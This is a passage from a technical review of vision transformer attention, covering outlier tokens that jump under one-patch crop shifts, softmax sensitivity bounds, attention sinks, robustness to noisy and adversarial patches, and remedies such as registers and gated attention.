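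CLIP-L/14-336px is the exception. Its classification accuracy rose when either set of features was removed, and rose more when the low-CDS features were removed. Ro and colleagues suggest that high-CDS features become more useful for classification as models get larger or process finer images. In DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2, the loss from removing low-CDS features also shrank with model size.

The split is also less clean in this model. Its low-CDS features are more active on outliers than on ordinary tokens, and its outliers keep fairly high norms after the high-CDS features are removed. Ro and colleagues noticed that many of its background patches also have raised norms, and they think the outliers share features with these patches. Each figure is the best of five probe training runs with random settings, so a gain of one or two points may partly reflect how well a probe happened to train.

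### Global information or background texture

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (October 2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues reached a different conclusion about what outliers carry. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and on high-norm patch tokens, then had a vision-language model describe the nine patches that most strongly activated each feature. Register features mostly matched high-level concepts, while outlier features matched background and texture. They propose that outliers are "texture sinks", which keep such information away from the rest of the model.

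They also removed the five most active features of each kind, which reduced the final patch tokens' similarity to the originals by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for outliers.

This is weak evidence against the global reading, mainly because of the choice of model. Varma and colleagues used layer 8 of the Small DINOv2 and counted the top 2.37% of tokens by norm as outliers, but Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no real outliers in this model's output. Its highest-norm patches weren't even more common in plain areas, and they were hardly more useful than ordinary patches for identifying the image's category (57.0% against 55.6%). Varma and colleagues may therefore have described a different kind of token from the outliers in CLIP or the giant DINOv2.

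The descriptions are also weak because they are based on what the patches look like, and outliers tend to land on plain background. A token from a patch of sky could contain the exact type of an aircraft and still be labelled "sky", because the label only shows where the token is. A probe can test what the token contains.

The removal results are also hard to interpret. Removing the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so it hardly mattered which features were removed. Varma and colleagues suggest that the registers work as a group with little spare capacity. Replacing one register with its average had a negligible effect, but replacing two lowered the similarity by about 0.5. The drop may also come from the autoencoder, whose reconstructions of registers had a similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting a reconstruction without removing any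 features would show how much of the drop comes from reconstruction error alone.

High norms don't always coincide with global information. In transformers that generate images, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the registers with the highest norms gave the worst probe results, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image.

Information about the whole image can also end up in patches without extreme norms. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how similar its token is to the CLS token. In a Base model trained on ImageNet labels, the highest scores were mostly on background patches. Masking more than half of the image, starting with these patches, didn't lower accuracy. Their pixels weren't needed for classification, so their tokens' similarity to the CLS token probably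 came from information elsewhere in the image.

Adding registers barely changed how often the highest-scoring patch was on the object (42.7% of images without registers, 41.5% with them), although the high norms disappeared. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are only one sign of a broader tendency to store global information in the background.

Ma and colleagues' results for the Large OpenCLIP model support this. Blocking attention from the patches to the CLS token lowered the outliers' norms by only 18%, but it raised a zero-shot segmentation score from 33.4 to 40.5. A test-time register, which targets the outliers directly, raised it only to 35.1. Much of the unwanted global information therefore seems to have been in tokens with ordinary norms. It is unknown whether these tokens also change position when the crop shifts, because the shift test groups them with the other non-outliers.

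## How softmax amplifies small changes, and what noise and altered patches do to attention

The softmax function divides a fixed total among the patches, so a patch can lose much of its attention because another patch's score rose a little. How much it loses depends on how the attention was distributed before the change.

### The derivative of an attention weight

Let $z_i$ be the score of patch i, meaning the scaled dot product of the CLS token's query with the patch's key. The attention weight of the patch is

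$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If the patch's own score changes, the numerator and the denominator both change, and the quotient rule gives a derivative of $a_i - a_i^2$. If the score of another patch j changes, only the denominator does, and the derivative is $-a_i a_j$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial z_j} = a_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j)$$

Here 1[i=j] is one if i and j are the same patch and zero otherwise. Since $a_i$ multiplies the whole expression, a small change in any score barely changes the attention on a patch that has very little of it. A patch's attention is most sensitive to the patch's own score when it has half of the total attention, because $a_i(1-a_i)$ then reaches its maximum of 0.25.

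Suppose an image has 196 patches, ignoring the CLS token's own weight. One patch of sky has a score of 8, another has 7, and the other 194 patches have 0. The exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 1, and their sum over all patches is about 4,272. The two patches of sky therefore get 70% and 26% of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.02%. If the two high scores swap, each changing by only 1, 44% of the total attention moves from the first patch of sky to the second, and so does the brightest spot on the heat map.

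In a diffuse map, the same change has little effect. If the first patch has a score of 1 and all the others have 0, the first patch gets 1.4% of the attention and the second patch gets 0.5%. Swapping these two scores moves less than 1% of the attention.

In both maps, the first patch gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the second, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. The maps differ only in the total attention the two patches get. The shift test removes this difference by rescaling the outlier map to sum to one. Two outliers whose scores differ by one get 73% and 27% of the rescaled map, even if together they had only 1% of the original attention. If they are ten patches apart and their scores swap, the EMD is 4.6, about the same as CLIP-L/14's average of 4.41.

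The heads' scores match each other closely, which still suggests that the outliers themselves change. This probably happens in an earlier layer, where the softmax can redistribute attention among similar patches before the register neurons respond to them.

### How sensitive attention can be

Strictly speaking, the softmax doesn't amplify changes in the scores. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the weights never change by more than half as much as the scores when both changes are measured in the same way. So if no score changes by more than 0.1, no weight can change by more than 5 percentage points. When the two scores in the example trade places, the weights change 0.44 times as much as the scores in the peaked map, which is close to the limit of 0.5, and 0.009 times as much in the diffuse map.

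Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, found a more precise limit for very small changes. It depends only on the largest weight $a_{(1)}$ and the second largest $a_{(2)}$:

$$\text{sensitivity} \le a_{(1)}\,(1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)})$$

On ImageNet images, this limit was on average only 3.5% above the exact value in a Large vision transformer. For maps of 196 patches like those in the example, it gives:

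| Two highest scores (all others 0) | Two largest weights | Limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5% and 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.4% and 0.5% | 0.014 |
| 8 and 7 | 70% and 26% | 0.39 |
| 7.5 and 7.5 | 47% and 47% | 0.47 |
| 12 and 7 | 99.2% and 0.7% | 0.014 |

Attention is therefore most sensitive when two patches split nearly all of it equally. A map with one dominant patch is about as stable as a diffuse one. If the leading score in the last row fell from 12 to 11 and the other rose from 7 to 8, the leading patch would still have 95% of the attention.

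These limits are of little use for larger changes. A map with one dominant patch stays almost the same until a change is large enough to put another patch ahead, and then nearly all the attention moves to that patch. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyzes an attention layer with random weights in which each token attends to a single other token. The stability of the output then depends on the probability that noise doesn't change which token each one attends to.

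*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a limit that also covers larger changes, as long as the scores stay within a range of width δ. For L tokens, the limit is $e^{\delta}/L$. With 196 patches and scores between 0 and 1, this is 0.014, the same as in the table. With scores between 0 and 8, it is about 15, which is useless because Nair's limit of one half always applies. The formula can therefore guarantee that a diffuse map is stable but not show that a peaked one is unstable.

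If a small change in the tokens causes a large change in the attention weights, the amplification must happen before the softmax, when the model computes the scores. Yudin and colleagues' limit for the whole attention computation includes this step:

$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\right)$$

J is the derivative of a head's output with respect to its input tokens X, P is the matrix of attention weights, and $M_i$ is the softmax derivative for token i. A combines the query and key matrices, $W_V$ is the value matrix, and the double bars denote how much a matrix can stretch a vector. X appears squared because larger tokens increase the sensitivity in two ways. They make the scores respond more to a given change in a token, since a score is a product of a query and a key. They also make the values longer, so a given change in the weights alters the output more.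 In the example, the second patch of sky would match the first patch's score if its key became one seventh longer. If all scores were twice as large, the same relative change would still make them equal, but it would shift more attention because the two patches would start with 88% and 12%.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that no single limit on sensitivity holds for all inputs, since sensitivity can grow with the size and number of the tokens. In a vision transformer, layer normalization controls the size of the tokens before each attention block. For tokens of limited size, one known limit grows with the square root of their number. Other things being equal, this limit would be only 1.5 times as high for CLIP-L/14-336px as for CLIP-L/14. These limits describe the worst case, and a one-patch shift may change the tokens in a much less harmful direction.

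Yudin and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this sensitivity. They tested a Base model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, after changing each pixel very slightly to mislead the model. The penalty raised accuracy on these altered images from 27.5% to 32.6% but lowered it on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. A version that favors diffuse attention reached 30.3% on the altered images without losing accuracy on the unaltered ones. Attention weights therefore seem to account for a small part of the model's vulnerability.

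A map can be stable without being useful. In the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), attention rollout was among the most stable methods on a Base model. It scored 0.09 on a scale where lower is more stable, compared with 17.18 for Grad-CAM++, which relies on gradients. But the rollout maps were nearly flat and highlighted no particular part of the image.

Differential attention, a newer design, computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple λ of one from the other to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this subtraction can make attention more sensitive to disturbances. Suppose that both maps are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, its usual starting value. Their difference changes 1.8 times as much as either map if a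 disturbance pushes them in opposite directions, but only 0.2 times as much if it pushes them in the same direction. In tests on five data sets, models with differential attention were generally as easy to mislead as standard ones, or easier. Stacking more layers helped against small disturbances but not against larger ones.

### Token overfocusing under noise

Researchers had seen attention jump under other disturbances well before the shift experiment. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) plotted attention as a 196 by 196 matrix of weights, where each row shows how one patch distributes its attention. The matrices had a few bright vertical lines because nearly all patches attended to the same few patches, which the researchers called token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, the lines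 could move to entirely different patches.

The main model in these tests was FAN, a transformer designed to withstand corrupted images. Overfocusing became more pronounced from the seventh layer on, and the deep layers all focused on the same patches. Most heads within a layer also focused on the same patches, and their attention maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.63. This looks much like the attention sinks in CLIP, where the outlier scores are almost the same in every head. But Guo and colleagues didn't measure token norms, so it is unclear whether their overfocused patches were outliers.

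They proposed two remedies. Token-aware average pooling (TAP) mixes each token with its neighbors before the attention block, and the model learns how large an area to use for each token. The attention diversification loss (ADL) is a training penalty that rises when different patches attend to the same places. For each row of the attention matrix, it sets small weights to zero and then takes the cosine similarity with the average row.

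The table shows the results on ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, a version of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog:

| FAN model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error | Error under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9 | 46.1 | 40.1 |
| With TAP | 84.3 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
| With ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 35.6 |
| With both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 33.9 |

With both remedies, the error fell most for noise, by an average of 5.3 points across the three kinds, compared with an average of 2.0 points across the other twelve corruptions.

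Attention also became much more similar between clean and noisy images, especially with ADL. One reason is that many patches now attended mostly to themselves. A patch that gives nearly all its attention to itself will keep doing so under moderate noise, as with the dominant patch in the last row of the sensitivity table. This stability wouldn't help with heat maps drawn from the CLS token, because a CLS token that attended only to itself would give no attention to the image patches.

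### Noise in a tenth of the patches

In the same year, Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, replaced a random 10% of an image's patches with noise. In one example, the Tiny RVT model's confidence in the correct category fell from 63.8% to 17.3%. Adding strong noise to the same patches, with the original content still partly visible, lowered it by only 2.5 percentage points. Over many images, the model's accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75% depending on which patches they replaced, compared with 79.2% on intact images.

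Attention also moved. In another example, the attention maps of the intact and altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.43. By comparison, the similarity would be 0.65 if the patches with 70% and 26% of the attention swapped shares, and 0.99 if the same swap happened in the diffuse map.

This experiment nearly isolates the effect of a patch's surroundings, which the shift test can't do. The intact patches keep their pixels and position embeddings, and the altered area is slightly smaller than the 14% of CLIP-B/16's patches that a one-patch shift replaces. The result suggests that new content elsewhere in the frame can be enough to redirect attention. However, a patch of pure noise is much more unusual than a strip of grass at the edge of a photo. The similarity also includes the attention that the noisy patches receive, which the shift test would leave out.

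Guo and colleagues then trained the model to keep its internal features the same when patches turn to noise. A small second network learned to pick the patches whose corruption would disturb the features most. In the example, the similarity of the attention maps rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Robustness improved only slightly, with the error on ImageNet-C falling from 57.0 to 55.7.

### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

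Whether attention helps or harms a model depends on what is in the altered patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT, the predecessor of DeiT3, with ResNet, a standard convolutional network, after training both in the same way. They altered some patches with everyday corruptions such as blur. Others they made adversarial, which means that they chose the pixels to make the model fail. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each model then got wrong:

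| Altered patches out of 196 | ResNet50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |

The transformer coped better than ResNet with corrupted patches and much worse with adversarial ones. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. Their attention maps showed the model giving less weight to a corrupted patch on the object, while an adversarial patch attracted attention from the whole image. Results from MLP-Mixer support this explanation. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but has no attention, and a single adversarial patch misled it on 31% of images, about as often as ResNet.

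The effect depends on the patch grid. When an adversarial patch of the same size lay across several of the model's patches, the failure rate for DeiT-Small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Gu and colleagues also moved finished adversarial patches without adapting them to the new position. After a diagonal move of one pixel, the failure rates were only 0.2% for DeiT-Small and 2.1% for DeiT-Tiny. After a diagonal move of 16 pixels, which lines the patch up with the grid again, they were 5.0% and 21.2%.

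Moving the patch 16 pixels resembles the shift experiment, since the same pixels end up in a neighboring slot. The patch lost most of its effect, but not all, so its pixels matter but don't alone determine its effect. Here too, several things change at once, because the patch now covers a different part of the image and exposes the part it covered before.

Gu and colleagues made DeiT more resistant by smoothing the softmax, dividing all scores by a temperature T greater than one before applying it. With T = 2, the scores of 8 and 7 become 4 and 3.5, and the weights fall from 70% and 26% to 19% and 12%. If the two scores trade places, 8% of the attention moves instead of 44%. Smoothing rarely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, but nobody seems to have tried it on CLIP in the shift test.

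*Corrupting Attention* (2026) finds that changes too small to see can disrupt attention in object-detection transformers and make detection much worse. Because these changes are deliberate, they show how far attention can move in the worst case, not how far it usually moves under a random disturbance.

### Stable attention without better robustness

These results suggest that stable attention may be a sign of a robust model. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) tested this idea more directly. The study trained Small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories in three ways. Some started from random weights, some started from the weights of a self-supervised teacher, and others started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps.

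Robustness here means the accuracy on four harder test sets, which include sketches and unusual photographs, as a share of the accuracy on ordinary images. The table also gives the cosine similarity between attention on clean and corrupted images, and the entropy of attention, which is higher for more diffuse maps:

| Training | Entropy | Attention similarity, clean to corrupted | Robustness (%) |
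|---|---|---|---|
| Copied attention | 3.61 | 0.810 | 48.5–49.0 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.14 | 0.742 | 49.1–49.6 |
| From scratch | 4.34 | 0.750 | 41.7–42.0 |

The robustness figures for copied attention come from runs that completed their full training schedule. Models trained from scratch had slightly more stable attention than models that started from the teacher's weights, but they were clearly less robust.

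The most stable attention was also the most concentrated. An entropy of 3.61 corresponds to equal attention on about 37 tokens, and 4.34 to about 77. If the softmax were the main source of instability, we would expect the more diffuse maps to change less. The queries and keys are a better explanation, because they also changed least in the models with copied attention. This fits Nair's result that any amplification must come from the scores.

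Ponnock then changed the attention deliberately by adding ADL, the penalty Guo and colleagues had used. At its highest setting, ADL made different patches' attention less alike. This change was half as large as the difference between the copied-attention models and those that started from the teacher's weights. Average robustness changed by less than one percentage point at every setting, with no consistent trend. But with only three training runs per setting, the test could have missed an effect of a few points.

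It also barely changed how stable the attention was, lowering the similarity between clean and corrupted images by only 0.004. Making patches attend to different places didn't improve robustness in these models, but the experiment doesn't show what effect more stable attention would have had.

This result is compatible with the earlier success of ADL. Attention in Guo and colleagues' models could change freely, and many patches ended up attending to themselves. Ponnock's models were still trained to match the teacher's attention maps, which left little room for such a change. The models and data sets also differed in size.

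### Outliers that move when the model is rounded

Quantizing a model can shift its attention even when the image doesn't change. Quantization rounds the model's weights and activations to save memory and computation, and with 4 bits each number can take only 16 values. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) compared two Small DeiT3 models with the same architecture. One was trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, and the other was first trained on a larger collection with about 22,000 categories.

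At 4 bits, the bright spots that Kuang and Wong identify as outlier tokens moved across the image in the model trained on the standard collection but stayed in place in the other model. Rounding introduces many small errors throughout the network, so we would expect this movement if several patches are nearly tied and a slight change decides which becomes an outlier.

The evidence is thin, though. Kuang and Wong judged the movement by eye from maps of two images, drawn with a form of attention rollout that keeps only the brightest pixels and the strongest head. Rounding to 4 bits is also a severe disturbance. It cut accuracy from 81.3% to 66.9% in the model whose outliers moved and from 82.7% to 65.3% in the one whose outliers stayed in place, so the model with the steadier maps lost more accuracy. A firmer test would compare token norms at full precision and at 4 bits over many images, and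 count how many outliers remain on the same patches.

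## Which models show the instability

Ro and colleagues call contextual instability "an intrinsic property of outlier tokens". Readers could take this as a claim about vision transformers in general, but there are three such claims, and they need different evidence:

1. The architecture permits the instability.
2. Standard trained models that have outliers show it.
3. Every vision transformer must show it.

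CLIP alone establishes that the architecture permits it, because CLIP's image network is an ordinary vision transformer.

A vision transformer's architecture alone doesn't make its attention unstable. If a model's query matrices contained only zeros, every score would be zero, every token would get the same attention, and the map would never change. Nobody would use such a model, but it could have the same architecture as CLIP. Whether a trained model shows the instability depends on whether it has outliers and whether those outliers jump.

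### Shift tests on DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2

Ro and colleagues ran the one-patch shift test on three other models, again with 1,000 ImageNet images, one per category. They used only the Base versions, to compare the models at the same size, and chose the layer and the norm cutoff separately for each model:

| Model | Layer | Norm cutoff | EMD, non-outlier | EMD, outlier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
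| DINOv2 | 11 of 12 | 100 | 0.61 | 6.96 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 | 9 of 12 | 500 | 0.38 | 5.97 | 15.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 12 of 12 | 150 | 3.75 | 7.18 | 1.9 |

The outliers moved a long way in DINOv2, which learned from images alone, in DeiT3, which learned from labeled images, and in SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. This is good evidence that the instability doesn't depend on CLIP's training method.

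They may even be less stable than CLIP's. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a single outlier landing at random would score about 7.8 in DINOv2, which has 14-pixel patches, and 6.8 in the other two, assuming 16-pixel patches. DINOv2 and DeiT3 would then be at almost 90% of the random value, compared with 56% for CLIP-L/14. SigLIP2 would be slightly above the random value, which is possible if its outliers favor the border, because two points near the border are further apart on average than two points anywhere in the square. The images may also have been larger than 224 pixels, as Ro and colleagues don't give the input size for these models.

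The ordinary attention barely moved in DINOv2 and DeiT3, although a diffuse map would also get a low score. In SigLIP2 it moved by 3.75 patches, more than in any of the CLIP models. SigLIP2 has no CLS token, and Ro and colleagues don't explain which query they used instead, so I would not read much into this number.

The DeiT3 test found that outlier attention jumps in layer 9. People usually draw attention maps from the last layer, so the result doesn't show that the usual heat map jumps too.

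Ro and colleagues also averaged the contextual dependency scores of each token's active features, weighted by activation. This average rose steeply for the tokens with the highest norms in all three models. As with the scores of single features, though, this rise follows from the movement of the outliers and isn't independent evidence.

### Which models have outliers at all

A March 2026 cross-architecture study by Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the norms of the final patch tokens on 5,000 ImageNet images. It shows which models have outliers that could jump when the input shifts, though it didn't include a shift test.

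Darcet and colleagues linked outliers to large models, with more than about 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in much smaller ones too. In OpenCLIP's Base version, the token norms form two clearly separate groups, and there are at least as many high-norm tokens as in the Huge version. The small DeiT3 is less clear, because most of its norms lie between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to 1,400, and its feature maps look noisy rather than showing a few bright spots. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also reports high-norm tokens in the small DeiT3, which registers only partly reduced.

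Other models, including DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, have no visible outliers in their output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found massive activations in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 but not in the Large version of MAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Massive activations are single entries of a token vector that are far larger than the rest and give the token its high norm.

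Even a large, fully trained vision transformer doesn't necessarily develop outliers. Training method seems to matter at least as much as size. MAE may be a special case because its training includes a spare token that can act as a register. When the researchers replaced that token's features with fixed averages in fine-tuned models, accuracy didn't change.

In a model without outliers, the outlier score has nothing to measure. Its attention could still be unstable in other ways.

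### Swin and PVT

The Swin and PVT models have high-norm tokens too, but these seem to play a different role. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers to predict either a token's position or the category of the whole image from a single token. The figures are percentages correct, with the top 2% of norms counted as outliers:

| Model | Position, ordinary → outlier | Image category, ordinary → outlier |
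|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.5 → 7.6 | 50.0 → 68.3 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 → 13.4 | 74.1 → 76.2 |
| PVT-B2 | 37.8 → 100 | 69.3 → 63.5 |

In Swin, the high-norm tokens form clusters on meaningful parts of the image instead of isolated spots on the background. If the norms follow the content, these tokens should be fairly stable under a shift.

The perfect score for PVT's outliers is suspicious. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute it to PVT's convolutions, which preserve information about position, but the ordinary tokens go through the same convolutions and the classifier places only 38% of them correctly. PVT's final grid has 7 by 7 tokens, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token were nearly always in the same position, such as a corner, a classifier could get a perfect score just by recognizing that the token is an outlier. A map of where the outliers occur would show whether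 this is the case. If it is, PVT's outliers would stay fixed in the frame when the input shifts, unlike CLIP's.

### The disagreement over DINOv2

Ro and colleagues found outliers in the Base version of DINOv2, while Baxevanakis and colleagues found practically none. Both can be right, because the first group measured the norms before the final block and the second measured them after it.

The final block shrinks outliers in the Large version. Ma and colleagues measured its norms after the second-to-last block to avoid a sharp drop in the last one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also found massive activations in this model's later layers but not in its output. Each block only adds to a token, so the last block must add a vector that points roughly opposite to the outlier token's existing vector.

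This explanation is an inference for the Base version. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* names DINOv2's Small version as a model without massive activations and doesn't name the Base version. This is consistent with the explanation but only weakly supports it. Anyone with the Base model could check by plotting the norms after each of its 12 blocks.

The same drop may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in the Large version that dominate the attention map but have ordinary norms in the feature map. The attention in the last block depends on the tokens that enter it, while the feature map shows the tokens that leave it. A token could enter with a norm of 500, attract a lot of attention, and leave with a norm of 50. If so, these patches are outliers whose norms drop in the last block, rather than a separate kind of attention sink.

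The Small version is harder to classify. *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) reports that this model also repurposes patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues found some tokens with unusually long keys in its last block, but most of these looked ordinary in the output. Perhaps the Small version has a milder form of the same behavior, without the extreme norms.

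### Why sinks form

The softmax is partly responsible because it forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, as Su and colleagues emphasize. The easiest way for a head to leave a token unchanged is then to put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is called a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how small that value vector has to be. Suppose a head gives the sink at least a share 1 − ε of its attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. Then the sink's value vector v satisfies

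$$\|v\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This is because the other tokens together get at most ε of the attention, so they can cancel at most εV. For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention, V is 1 and δ is 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.16.

In another experiment, a single attention head was trained on a task that requires no-ops. The head had to output zero for some random vectors and reproduce the others. It could in principle have produced the zeros by combining values that cancel out, but in every run it learned to use a sink with a value near zero.

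A sink can instead send the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. They found both kinds in the giant DINOv2. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to all tokens.

To test this interpretation, they changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero barely changed these tokens, but replacing it with an ordinary patch's value changed them more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with the value of a sink from a different image changed the tokens much less than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast doesn't depend on the image.

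This may explain why outliers jump so easily. If a sink contributes either nothing or roughly the same vector for every image, it hardly matters which patch of sky holds it, as long as one does. Training would then do little to keep the sink in one place. Fesser and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The need for no-ops can't fully explain the outliers, since DINO and MAE use the same softmax and have none on their patches. A model also has to learn to meet that need with outliers, which took the giant DINOv2 a third of its training. Scale probably makes outliers more likely, but a large model isn't necessary, since the small OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models have them too.

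### Changing the softmax

If sinks form because attention must sum to one, an obvious remedy is to drop that requirement. One version adds 1 to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If all 196 patches have a score of −5, the weights now sum to 57%. If the scores are all −10, the weights sum to less than 1%, so the head outputs almost nothing. The ordinary softmax would give each patch about 0.5% in both cases.

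This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are both zero. A more flexible version lets the model learn the imaginary token's key and value. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* tested both on GPT-2, a small language model. The massive activations disappeared with the learned key and value, and the model performed just as well. They remained when the key and value were zero, and also when the model instead added a learned constant vector to the attention output.

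Vision models don't respond in quite the same way. The researchers behind *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, compared several remedies in a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Remedy | High-norm patches | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | Gone | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Learned extra key and value | Fewer, but some remain | 86.5 | 52.7 |
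| Learned constant added to the output | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall | 86.3 | 52.2 |

The extra key and value worked less well here than in GPT-2, and the added constant worked better. The performance differences were small, and the model without any remedy had the best segmentation score. Outliers apparently did little harm in these two tests.

### Gated attention

A gate gives the head another way to add almost nothing to a token. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token being updated. When those numbers are near zero, where the head attends has almost no effect on the token.

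*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that models without gates developed a sink on the first token during training, while the effect was much weaker in gated models. Fesser and colleagues got a more complicated result with vision transformers. They trained Large models for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and counted the sinks of each kind per image:

| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
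|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 |
| Gated, with global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, as intended, but the number of broadcast sinks rose about fortyfold. The global pathway, meant to fix this, computes one weighted average of all tokens and adds it back to each of them, so no single token has to broadcast. A training penalty discourages the attention heads from sending the same vector to every token. Without the gate, the pathway and penalty cut the broadcast sinks to 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell to 54.9%.

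I therefore wouldn't assume that gated attention makes attention maps stable. The gated model had about eleven times as many sinks in total as the standard one, and any sinks on patches could move when the crop shifts. But these results come from short training runs with one method, and the standard model had few sinks.

### Models that nobody has tested

The published shift results cover six models: three versions of CLIP and the Base versions of DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2. All six have outliers that move much further than the rest of the attention. This supports the claim that standard trained models with outliers show the instability, although six models from four families is a small sample. The results don't include the larger versions of DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2.

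Models with registers are also missing. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that the massive activations were always in the same register, which also got most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. A register has no position in the image, so this attention sink can't move from patch to patch.

Models with rotary position encoding also appear to be untested, and they would not cleanly separate the effect of position from that of the image border. The CLS token and the registers aren't in the grid, so the designer has to decide how to rotate them. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent design with rotary encoding and four registers, points out that rotating only the patches creates an unwanted positional bias, because a patch's similarity to a register then depends on the patch's angle. An unrotated CLS token would have the same bias, so its attention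 to a patch could change when the patch moves to a new slot, even if nothing changes at the border.

The test would need changes for models with windowed attention, such as Swin. Swin progressively merges neighboring patches, so the crop would have to move by 32 pixels, the width of a final token, for the tokens to line up. The shift could also change which patches share a window. If a sink jumped, the cause could be this regrouping, the new positions, or the new content at the border.

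DINO and MAE would be simpler to test and probably more informative. They are plain vision transformers like CLIP, but without the outliers. If their attention stayed on the same content after a one-patch shift, that would suggest the large jumps depend on outliers. If their strongest attention jumped too, jumps involving outliers would be only one form of a broader instability.

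## What unstable attention means for attention as an explanation

A change in a heat map after a one-patch shift does not by itself show that the map never explained the model's output, because a map's stability and its faithfulness are different properties.

### Stable maps and faithful maps

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. A map can be stable without being faithful. Suppose a separate program marked the dog's face in every photo without using anything CLIP computed. Its map would follow the image content perfectly and score zero in the shift test, but it would contain no information about CLIP.

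A faithful map can also be unstable. If CLIP recognized a dog mainly by its ear in one crop and by its muzzle in the next, a faithful map would have to change too.

Attention can even stay nearly the same while the output changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that are told not to use a certain word. In the cases with the strongest pull toward the word, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still have differed, but the average attention can't explain why the model obeyed only sometimes.

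Stable attention isn't a reliable sign of a robust model either, as Ponnock's comparison of training methods showed.

### The argument from instability

The case against attention maps needs four premises:

1. The two crops show the same content.
2. The model makes the same prediction for both.
3. The two attention maps differ.
4. A model that makes the same prediction from the same content does so for the same reasons.

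If all four are true, the two maps can't both show the model's reasons.

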